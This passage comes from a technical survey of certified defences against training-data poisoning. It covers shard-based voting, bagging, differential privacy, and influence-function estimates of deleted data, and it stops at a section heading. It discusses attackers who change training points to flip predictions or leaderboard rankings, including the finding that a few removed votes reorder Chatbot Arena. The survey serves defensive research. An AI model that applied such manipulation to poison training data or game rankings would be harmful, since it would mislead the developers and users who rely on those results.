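| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With k shards, no certificate can exceed k/2 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. More shards raise this ceiling but leave each model with less training data. On the digits, a model trained on only 20 images is right half the time, yet the majority vote of 3,000 such models is still accurate. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighs the higher ceiling for a typical image. With 1,000 shards, the vote classifies fewer than half the images correctly even before any training data is changed.

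### Getting more from the same votes

Two refinements still use voting but count more carefully what a changed point can do. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the training sets overlap. It splits the data into kd small parts and trains kd models on d parts each, using every part in d models. Each model still sees about 1/k of the data and each point still reaches 1/k of the models, so these fractions alone show no improvement.

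The improvement comes from knowing how the d models that share a part currently vote. If a model that votes for the leader switches to the runner-up, the gap narrows by two. A model that votes for a third class can narrow it by one, and one that already votes for the runner-up can't narrow it. The certificate adds up these numbers for each part and assumes the attacker picks the parts with the largest totals.

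With d = 16, the earlier example would have 4,000 models and, at the same vote shares, a gap of 2,400 − 960 = 1,440 votes. A part whose 16 models all vote for the leader can close the gap by 32 votes, but the average part can close it by only about 21.8. Ignoring ties, the certificate is therefore between 45 and 66 changes, depending on how evenly the votes are spread over the parts.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) also uses the 40 votes for other classes. The two classes with the most votes go into a second round, where each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If 25 of those 40 models prefer "cat" to "dog", the second count is 175 to 75. The gap grows from 90 to 100, so the second round withstands at least 49 changes.

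A run-off also gives the attacker new options. The attacker can push two other classes past "cat" in the first round. Moving one vote from "cat" to a rival narrows the gap to that rival by two and the gap to the other by one, for a total of three. If the third-placed class has 25 votes, the gaps are 90 and 125, so the attacker needs at least 72 changes. The attacker can also lift a third class past "dog" and have it beat "cat" in the second round. The certificate is one less than the smallest number of changes that any of these attacks could require.

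The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. The last two rows show results from Rezaei and colleagues, who train several networks on each shard with different seeds and average the networks' scores before the vote.

| Method | Networks trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
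| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Run-off, 16 networks per shard | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| Run-off, 32 networks per shard | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

In the last row, going from 16 to 32 networks per shard added 20 points at 20 changes, but the same increase added less than half a point at any number of changes on the traffic signs. Something other than the number of networks may explain the jump.

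For 20 changes, a plain vote with more shards does better than most of these refinements. Wang and colleagues report 34.01% with 250 shards. The run-off needs no extra training. For overlapping training sets with k = 250 and d = 16, Rezaei and colleagues put the training time at 47 hours on one graphics card, compared with about three hours for the plain vote.

### Many predictions, one altered dataset

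As the first section explained, certifying each test input separately can understate the accuracy that survives poisoning, and this also happens with voting. Suppose three models vote on three test inputs. Models 1 and 2 are right about the first input, models 2 and 3 about the second, and models 1 and 3 about the third, and the remaining model is wrong each time. An attacker can flip any one of these predictions by changing the vote of one model that got it right, so none can be certified against a change to one model. But each model is right about only two inputs, so an attacker who controls just one model can flip at most two of the three predictions.

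In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compute such guarantees with an integer programme. A yes-or-no variable for each training point records whether the attacker changes it, and a solver looks for the choice that flips the most test predictions. The number of predictions left unchanged is the guaranteed minimum, but which predictions survive depends on the attack.

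Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so Chen and colleagues split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the flipped predictions. The result is still sound, because letting the attacker use a different dataset for each group can only help the attacker. With one input per group, the method reduces to the ordinary certificates.

For a single change, the gain over certifying each image separately is small. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, Wang and colleagues found that separate certification guarantees an accuracy of 67.85%, while the true worst-case accuracy is 68.79%. On the digits, the two figures were the same.

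### Random subsets instead of shards

Voting among models is much older than these certificates. In bagging, each model trains on its own random sample of the data, and a point can appear in many samples. Bagging also gives a certificate, by the same reasoning as randomised smoothing. If most samples contain none of the changed points, most votes can't change.

Levine and Feizi compare training models on random samples with training them on disjoint shards, using 60,000 training points, 50 points per model and 200 changed labels. A random sample contains at least one changed label with probability 15.4%, while with disjoint shards the changes can affect at most 16.7% of the models. Under either approach, a prediction is safe if the winning class's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the corresponding percentage, so the two are almost equally strong in theory.

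In practice, disjoint shards certify more predictions than random samples do. The 15.4% applies to the vote over all possible samples, which nobody can compute. Smoothing an image takes up to 100,000 runs of one network, but here each vote requires training a new model. With only a few hundred or thousand models, the vote has to be estimated, so the margin of error weakens the certificate, which also has some probability of being wrong. Wang and colleagues report that earlier certificates based on random samples covered less than 40% of CIFAR-10 images for 10 changes and less than 25% for 20. Disjoint shards covered over 46% for 10 changes and about 34% for 20.

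The usual form of bagging is also a poor starting point because statisticians often give each model half of the data, so a single point can affect half of the votes. Chen and colleagues replace the random draws with hash functions that each split the data into shards differently. Each point is then used to train one model per hash function, and the developer can still choose any number of models and any sample size.

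Another randomised method changes labels instead of leaving out points. In 2020, Rosenfeld and co-authors proposed flipping each training label with a fixed probability and taking the most common prediction over all the noisy training sets. For linear classifiers, they could calculate this vote without training thousands of models. On CIFAR-10, the method certified half of the test images against 175 changed labels.

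Levine and Feizi raised this to 392 by using 1,000 shards of only 50 labels each. All the models share features that a network learned from all the images without using their labels, and the vote is 89.02% accurate. But this certificate covers only changed labels, because removing an image could change the shared features and therefore every vote.

### A certificate for an interpretability finding

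Random deletion can also certify claims about a model's internals. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that seem to produce a particular behaviour. They find the circuit for "crocodile" by running a search on a set of crocodile pictures, but swapping a few of the pictures can change the result.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) repeats the circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the pictures, deleting each picture with a probability of, for example, 60%. Each search votes on whether a given component belongs to the circuit. The method keeps a component if more than 95% of votes favour it, rejects it if more than 95% oppose it, and otherwise abstains.

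Now let someone add, remove or replace one picture. With probability 0.6, the random deletion removes that picture anyway and the search sees the same subset as before. The vote can therefore move by at most 40 points, from just above 95% to just above 55%, and the majority stands. After two edits, it could move by 1 − 0.6² = 64%, which is too much. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, the number of edits covered is

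log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The proof guarantees only that the majority does not flip between inclusion and exclusion. Anani and colleagues claim more than this when they say that the decision itself stays the same. Suppose the search always includes a component, except when one newly added picture is present. Before the addition, the vote is 100%. Afterwards it is 60%, and a new analysis with the 95% threshold abstains and drops the component from the circuit.

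The resulting circuits were smaller and often worked better. In a network trained on ImageNet, they kept 34% of the components instead of 70% and, when run on their own, recognised 95% of the images instead of 83%. On three language tasks with GPT-2, they matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits while using 38% to 75% fewer connections. The certificate does not guarantee these measured gains, and it applies to the pictures used in the search, not the data that trained the network.

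### Privately trained models

Differentially private training limits the influence of each record directly, without shards. The first section used the privacy inequality for a single changed point. For r changes it applies r times over, so e^ε becomes e^(rε) when δ = 0. Suppose a private training procedure returns a model that predicts "approve" with probability 0.9 and "refuse" with probability 0.1, and ε = 0.1. After r changes, "approve" still has a probability of at least 0.9e^(−0.1r), and "refuse" has at most 0.1e^(0.1r). The first stays above the second as long as

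e^(2 × r × 0.1) < 9,

which holds up to r = 10.

A slightly different argument certifies more changes. The probability of "refuse" can't exceed one half while 0.1e^(0.1r) is below 0.5, which holds up to r = 16. But at ε = 1, both arguments certify only one change.

Estimating the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 requires training many models. The certificate covers the same kind of change as the privacy guarantee, such as adding or removing a record, or replacing one. Chen and colleagues point out that it applies only to private training procedures.

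### Stable on average

Soloff, Barber and Willett proved a guarantee for bagging that makes no assumptions about the data or the training procedure. It applies to any output between 0 and 1, such as a predicted probability. Let p be the chance that a random sample contains a given point, and average the output over all possible samples. If someone then deletes one of the n training points at random, the average squared change in the output is at most

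(1 / (4(n − 1))) · p / (1 − p).

For 1,000 points and samples of half the data, this bound is about 0.00025, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.016. It implies that at most 25 of the 1,000 points can each move the output by 0.1 or more. But because the bound is on an average, a single point could still move the output by as much as 0.5, so the bound gives no removal radius. With disjoint shards, each point can affect at most one of the k votes.

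In September 2026, Barber and Samworth extended the result to any method that averages over randomly altered data, and to any random change to the data that the user wants to guard against. Their bound on the average squared change in the output depends on how well the added randomness masks the change to the data. When data is missing, for example, the method hides more of the data at random and averages the results. If it hides about λ times as much as is typically missing, the average squared change is roughly 1/λ or less, provided that what goes missing doesn't depend too strongly on the data.

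They also compare their bounds with those from a privacy argument. In the bagging example, the privacy argument gives a bound of p² = 0.25 on the average squared change, regardless of the dataset's size. The direct bound is a thousand times smaller because it averages over the deleted points, most of which have very little effect.

### The price of small shards

Wang and Feizi tested disjoint shards on a larger dataset, 1.28 million ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They made the networks narrower as the number of shards grew, so that the whole ensemble took less time to train than one large network. The last column of the table below shows the most that a unanimous vote could certify, and the lower figure applies to classes that lose ties.

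| Shards | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 0 changes |
| 3 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 1 |
| 4 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 1 or 2 |
| 7 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 3 |
| 9 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 4 |
| 16 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 7 or 8 |

Certifying predictions against even one change to the 1.28 million training images lowers accuracy by almost 17 points, and the certificate covers only images on which all three models agree. Using narrower networks accounts for little of this loss. A network as narrow as those used for four shards was still 50.72% accurate when trained on all the data.

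Splitting the data into shards reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. If an answer counts as correct whenever the right class is among the first 100 guesses, accuracy falls from 97% with one model to 83% with 16 shards. As a rule of thumb for choosing the number of shards, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of training points one model needs for acceptable accuracy.

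### Could another method avoid the trade?

Other methods probably can't improve much on voting if a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) is right. The conjecture is that if even the best learning method needs n clean training points to classify a given input reliably, an attacker can defeat any method trained on N points by changing about N/n of them, up to a constant factor. If a task needs 1,000 points and the dataset has 50,000, the limit is some constant times 50. Splitting the dataset into shards of 1,000 points gives 50 models and certificates of up to 25 changes, so voting would already be within a constant factor of the best possible.

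The main argument for the conjecture compares two possible sources of data, U and V, for which the correct answer differs. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ points to tell the sources apart. An attacker can turn N points drawn from U into a perfect sample from V by changing δN of them on average. The product of these two numbers is about N, so for a fixed N, if a task needs twice as much data, an attacker has to change only half as many points.

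Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three settings and left the general case open. In the first, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's label. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorise every label. In the third, each class is a round, normally distributed cloud of points. The conjecture allows for constant factors, so refinements such as the run-off can still help.

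This limit assumes an attacker who can both insert and remove points. It doesn't apply to removals alone, so a method designed only for deletion requests might do much better than N/n. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifier in the first section could tolerate two deletions but not a single insertion.

If the conjecture is true, the best way to get larger certificates is to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training each model on randomly distorted copies of its images, a standard technique called data augmentation. The models then needed only half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. This allowed more shards, which doubled the number of certified changes on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs at similar accuracy. Starting every model from one large pretrained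 network could reduce the data needed much further, but the certificate would then cover only the data in the shards, because a change to the pretraining data could affect every model.

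## What do influence functions say about removed data, and why is that not a proof?

Voting gets its guarantee by training many models, each on a small part of the data. Most developers have a single model trained on everything, and retraining it to test a deletion can take weeks. An influence function uses the trained model alone to make a first-order estimate of how the model would change if training gave one point less weight or left it out. These estimates help people find mislabelled data and small groups of training points whose removal would change a prediction. But they come with no error bound, so they can't certify that a prediction will stay the same.

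### Differentiating the trained model

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n training points. Give one point z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L is the loss on a single point. At the new minimum θ̂(ε) the gradient is zero:

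∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term becomes H times the rate at which the parameters move, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for the rate gives

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Each point has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. If we assume that the parameters keep moving at the same rate all the way there, they change by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). To get the effect on the model's score f(x) for a test input, multiply by the gradient of that score:

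change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Points that the model fits badly have large gradients, so they tend to have more influence. The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. If the loss barely rises in some direction, a single point can move the parameters a long way in that direction.

Inverting H directly would take too much computation for a large model. Koh and Liang instead solve Hs = ∇f(x) approximately, once for each test input. Computing each training point's influence on that input then takes one dot product of s with the point's gradient.

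A simple example is a model that consists of one number, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10. With half the squared distance as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the last point is 4 − 10 = −6, so the estimated effect of deleting it is −6/4 = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the average falls from 4 to 2. The gap shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 1,000 points it would be 0.1% of the actual change. On logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

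### Adding up a group

To estimate the effect of removing several points, people add up the points' individual influences. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on five datasets with logistic regression. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups of similar or influential points, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained without each group. The estimates ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they were often far from the actual effects and usually too small.

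An estimate that is too small makes a prediction look more stable than it is. If the true effect of each removal is twice the estimate, half as many removals may be enough to change the answer. Koh and colleagues also built counterexamples to the usual pattern, so we can't correct the estimates by assuming they always err in the same direction.

### Searching for a set that flips a prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used summed influences to look for the smallest set of training points whose removal flips a given prediction. Their basic search has three steps:

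1. Estimate how much the removal of each training point would change the predicted probability.
2. Sort the points and add up their effects, starting with those that push hardest towards the other class.
3. Stop when the estimated probability crosses the threshold between the classes. If it never does, report that the search found nothing.

An improved version then updates the parameters as if those points had been removed, recomputes the influences and looks for a smaller set within the original one. It took 2.3 passes on average. Yang and colleagues tried it on five tasks in which a logistic regression sorts texts into two classes, using either word counts or features from BERT, an older language model. They retrained without each set to check whether the prediction actually flipped. The figures in the table are shares of all test texts.

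| Task | Word counts: set found | Flipped on retraining | BERT features: set found | Flipped on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grading | 12% | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Emotion | 91% | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 53% | 44% |
| Tweet sentiment | 99% | 91% | 90% | 68% |

When the search found a set for a tweet with BERT features, removing that set failed to flip the prediction about a quarter of the time. The sets averaged between 134 and 569 training points, depending on the task and features, but some were tiny. The model had wrongly classed one favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training example flipped that prediction. The example was a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest a decision, by arguing that the examples behind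 it were mislabelled or irrelevant.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

If removing k training points and retraining changes a prediction, no sound method can certify that prediction against k removals. This holds however the points were found, even if the influence estimate was very inaccurate, because retraining proves that the prediction changes. Like a successful attack on an image, a set of points confirmed this way gives an upper bound on how much change the prediction can withstand.

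A failed search for a flipping set gives no lower bound on the size of such a set. In the essay task, the search found nothing for about nine out of ten essays, yet a flipping set almost certainly exists for every one. Removing all the training essays with the predicted grade would leave the retrained model with examples of only the other grade. Because the search missed even this crude solution, its failure can hardly rule out a small, carefully chosen set.

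Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed much the same method for statistical conclusions. They give every observation a weight, approximate the result as a linear function of the weights, and drop the observations whose removal should move the result furthest towards the opposite conclusion. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, they found that removing a single observation out of 16,500 changes the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results they examined seemed to hold even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed. They recommend rerunning the analysis once without the suggested points. The resulting change is an exact lower bound on the worst possible change, because the worst set must change the result at least as much as the set they tried.

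### Two votes out of 57,477

Leaderboards for language models turned out to be strikingly fragile in this sense. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site gives each model a score θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

Fitting the scores to the votes is a form of logistic regression, so influence functions apply directly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the votes with the most influence on the gap between two closely ranked models, removed them and recomputed all the scores. In a historical set of 57,477 votes, removing two votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. The runner-up had lost those two comparisons to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were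 in the top five.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to adding and reversing votes. The table shows how many changes each search needed to replace the top-ranked model.

| Leaderboard | Votes | Removed, 2025 search | Removed, 2026 search | Reversed, 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
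| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The ranking on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much harder to change by removing data than the others. On WebDev Arena, the later search needed ten times as many removals as the earlier one. The two searches may have handled ties differently, but either way, each number is only the fewest removals that search found.

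Oyarhoseini and colleagues label a leaderboard "robust" when their search finds no change within a budget of 5% of the votes, but this does not certify that no such change exists. On WebDev Arena, the label applies to added votes, with a budget of about 525, although reversing 12 votes was enough. Reversing a vote amounts to deleting it and adding its opposite, so 525 well-chosen additions could probably do the same. They also tried a stricter test, which counts a change only if the new leader's confidence interval lies entirely above the old leader's. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but several leaderboards still failed.

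### What the estimate leaves out in linear regression

Linear regression has an exact formula for the effect of deleting one point, which makes the error in the influence estimate visible. Each point has a leverage h between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly its own label pulls the fitted line towards it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out that the true change is the influence estimate multiplied by

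1 / (1 − h).

The influence estimate lacks this factor because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Deleting a point removes both its pull on the line and its resistance to the pull of the other points, but a first-order estimate ignores the lost resistance. In the average of four numbers, each has a leverage of 1/4, so the estimate of −1.5 must be multiplied by 4/3 to get the true change of −2. The estimate is half the true effect at h = 0.5 and a tenth of it at h = 0.9.

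Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to four points at x = 1, y = −1 and one outlier at x = 2, y = 10. The slope is 2. For such a line, a point's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of all the x², so the outlier's leverage is 4/8 = 0.5. If we delete the outlier, the drop in slope predicted by the influence estimate is 1.5, which would leave a slope of 0.5. The actual drop is 3, which leaves a slope of −1, so the estimate is wrong even about the slope's sign.

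### How similar points hide each other

Correcting each estimate for leverage makes it exact for removing a single point, but the sum of the corrected estimates is not exact for removing several points together. If a second, identical outlier is added to the example, the slope rises to 3 and each outlier has a leverage of 1/3.

| | One outlier | Two identical outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Slope with all the data | 2 | 3 |
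| Predicted slope without the outliers, summed influences | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Predicted slope, summed exact effects of single removals | −1 | 1 |
| True slope without the outliers | −1 | −1 |

Deleting either outlier alone lowers the slope only from 3 to 2, because the other one still holds the line up. Deleting both lowers it by 4, which is four times the effect of deleting one. Hu and colleagues prove that removing c identical copies has

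c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1. Points can also work against each other, so that removing a second point undoes part of the effect of removing the first. A search that ranks points by their separate effects can then choose a pair that does less damage than one of its members.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) showed that these failures don't require contrived data. In one simulation, 1,000 points follow a downward trend and one point lies a million units away on both axes. The fitted line slopes upward and passes almost exactly through the distant point. Because that point's error is nearly zero, its estimated influence is too, and the search removes an ordinary point instead. In another simulation, ten outliers among 1,010 points change the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Neither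 summing estimated influences nor summing exact effects found these outliers.

The same thing happened with real measurements. In a dataset of 65,539 observations of gene activity in mice, removing 172 of them changes the sign of the relationship between two genes. Both summing methods predicted that even removing 656 would not change the sign, and refitting without the 656 points they chose did not change it. In a dataset of 340 house sales, they also missed three whose removal reverses the estimated effect of swimming pool size on price.

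A slower search passed every test. It removes the most influential point, refits the line, recomputes the effects of the remaining points and repeats. Once one of two similar outliers is gone, the effect of the other becomes visible. This search took 75 seconds on 75,000 points with 50 features, while summing influences took 0.03 seconds. But Huang, Burt and colleagues also give artificial datasets on which it fails, so an empty result doesn't prove stability either. A proof needs a bound on the approximation's error or an exact audit of the regression, both of which exist for some simple models.

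### What breaks in deep networks

The derivation assumed that training reaches a single best set of parameters and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Deep networks satisfy neither condition. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. The network therefore has infinitely many equally good settings, connected by a path along which the loss is flat, and a Hessian with a flat direction has no inverse.

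The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Where the true curvature is close to zero, the estimate then depends almost entirely on λ. Lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the estimated movement in such a direction by about ten, even though the model and data are unchanged.

Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The gradient is then not zero, and further training would change the predictions even if no data were removed. Koh and Liang tested this case on a network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. With damping, the predicted and actual effects of removing single images had a correlation of 0.86. However, they continued training from the existing parameters, so the test did not measure what a fresh training run would produce.

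In 2022, Bae and co-authors found that the damped calculation in a deep network roughly approximates the result of making the trained network do worse on one example while keeping its parameters and its other outputs close to what they were. A company that deletes a record and retrains from scratch gets a different model from the one this calculation approximates, though the approximation may still be useful.

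The result of retraining from scratch also depends on the random seed, and changing the seed can easily affect it more than removing one example. If a retrained network makes a different prediction, the deletion may not be the cause. To confirm a flipping set for a deep network, one has to fix the seed or compare many runs with and without the points.

For large networks, even the Hessian is too large to compute. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Practical methods replace it with something much simpler. K-FAC treats the layers separately and approximates each layer's part by a combination of two smaller matrices. The crudest method ignores curvature and only compares gradients. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found that the results for language models can also depend on which layers people include.

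### The evidence from language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether these approximations find the right training data. They trained one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any of the sentences that had a certain property, such as containing "himself" or "herself". When only the first model learned the corresponding rule, they knew that the removed sentences had taught it. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed. The largest models were trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

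For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences came from the right group. The best figure was 51% for words such as "anymore" that need a negation and for word order in questions, and 30% for "himself" and "herself". An ordinary search for shared words found the "himself" sentences perfectly, but it did worse than influence scores on most other tests. Many of the top-ten sentences from outside the right group were still relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee can help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself".

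Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. In 2025, Ruis and co-authors also found low rates in larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

There is better evidence that the rankings pick out sentences that matter as a group. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed. For 15 grammatical rules, they removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the construction in question, and this lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. But they warn that the scores do not predict how large the effect of retraining will be and may miss groups of sentences that matter only together.

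Such groups are probably common in web text. If a thousand pages state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each can have an influence close to zero even if deleting all thousand would make the model lose the fact. Identifying the whole group by other means is also hard. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with a model trained on Wikipedia that had learned about 660 well-documented facts. They removed every sentence in which they could match both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one half, and trained a new model. The new model lost 261 of the facts and kept about 400.

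Researchers can check an influence score for a small model by retraining the model without the data in question. For the largest language models, retraining takes far too much computing to do for one prediction. An influence score for such a model is therefore usually an unchecked estimate, even when it correctly identifies a set of documents on which the prediction depends.

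## When can an influence-based update carry a guarantee?

An influence estimate can support a guarantee if its error has a proven limit. For linear models with a convex loss, we can prove such a limit because the loss has a single minimum and its curvature can be bounded. Guaranteeing the same update on a deep network requires constants that developers can only estimate. The main alternative for networks avoids those constants but adds so much noise that accuracy can collapse.

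### Auditing a regression

The previous section described searches for a small group of observations whose removal flips the sign of a regression coefficient. Proving that no such group exists is much harder. Work on both problems is called robustness auditing.

For a line through the origin with one feature, it is easy to prove whether deleting data points can change the slope's sign. The slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the x². The divisor is always positive, so the slope has the same sign as the sum of the products. Suppose the products are 6, 4, 3, −2 and −3, which add up to 8. Deleting the largest leaves 2, and deleting the next largest as well leaves −2. No other choice of one or two points lowers the sum more, so the slope stays positive after any single deletion but can turn negative after two.

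This method fails with a second feature because each coefficient then depends on how the two features vary together, which changes with every deletion. If we knew what the second coefficient would be after the deletions, we could still find a lower bound quickly by letting each observation keep a weight between 0 and 1 and using a solver to find the smallest total reduction in weight that brings the first coefficient to zero. But a proof has to cover every value the second coefficient could take. With p features there are p − 1 such unknowns, so the work grows exponentially with p.

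Azar and colleagues cite proofs that several versions of the problem are computationally intractable. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022, *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*) therefore looked for algorithms with proved guarantees when there are only a few features. Freund and Hopkins (2023, *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*) used a general-purpose optimiser. The optimiser found small influential groups better than earlier methods did, but ruling out such groups remained a serious bottleneck with three or more features. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024, *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*) produced the first non-trivial certificates for four or more features. Their algorithm ran on well-known economic datasets with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of observations.

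An exact formula shows what such a proof has to bound. Let X be the matrix of features, S the set of deleted observations, and e_i the error of the original fit on observation i. Deleting S lowers the coefficients by

(XᵀX − X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹ · (sum of x_i e_i over S).

The influence estimate leaves out the second matrix, which is the curvature lost with the deleted observations. A certificate for k removals needs bounds on both the sum and the lost curvature that hold for every possible S. With 1,000 observations at x = 1 or x = −1 and errors of at most 1, deleting k of them changes the slope by at most k/(1,000 − k). A slope of 0.1 therefore stays positive after any 90 deletions.

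This simple bound adds up the lengths of the deleted observations, as if they all pointed in the same direction. With 10,000 observations and 100 independent, standardised features, the smallest curvature is about 8,100 and each observation has a squared length of about 100, so the bound cannot certify more than about 80 deletions. A better certificate has to use the fact that most observations point in different directions.

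Azar and colleagues asked how many removals ordinary least squares should withstand when the data are well behaved. With n observations and p features, the worst removal of k observations adds no more error than the fit already had, as long as k is much smaller than √(np)/log n. If k is a fixed fraction of n, the worst removal changes the coefficients substantially even in clean data. These results hold with high probability for data drawn independently from a suitable distribution, so they don't certify any particular dataset. Extreme values made the cash-transfer result in the first section fragile, but in a study based on satellite images of night lights, the influential observations came from only a few countries and years. Fitting with the Huber loss, which limits the effect of outliers, increased the number of removals needed to reverse the conclusion by more than 50% in the night-lights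 study and by a factor of two to six in the cash-transfer study.

### One Newton step away from the deleted point

Certified removal starts from a named deletion request instead of a search for the worst one. Guo and colleagues consider a linear model that minimises

L(w) = sum of ℓ(w·x_i, y_i) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓ is a convex loss and the last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Let w* be the trained weights and H the Hessian of the loss on the data that remain after a deletion. The update is

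w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹ (λw* + ∇ℓ(w*·x, y)),

where (x, y) is the deleted point. This is one step of Newton's method, which replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation and jumps to its minimum. It differs from the influence estimate of the previous section only in using the Hessian of the remaining data. In the earlier example of averaging 1, 2, 3 and 10, it gives the exact change of −2 instead of −1.5. The step is exact for any least-squares model, because the loss is already quadratic.

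For other losses, the step misses the new minimum slightly. The gradient of the remaining loss is zero at the minimum, so its length at w⁻ measures the miss. Guo and colleagues assume that every input has length at most 1, that the gradient of ℓ on one point has length at most C, and that the second derivative of ℓ has Lipschitz constant γ. They prove that the leftover gradient is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)).

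The proof first bounds the deleted point's contribution to the gradient by 2C, including its share of the regularisation. Regularisation gives the remaining loss a curvature of at least λ(n − 1) in every direction, so the update step has length at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)). The Hessian changes by at most γ(n − 1) times this length over the step, so the leftover gradient is at most γ(n − 1) times the length squared. For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 100,000 points and λ = 0.01, that is 0.1.

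### Hiding what is left

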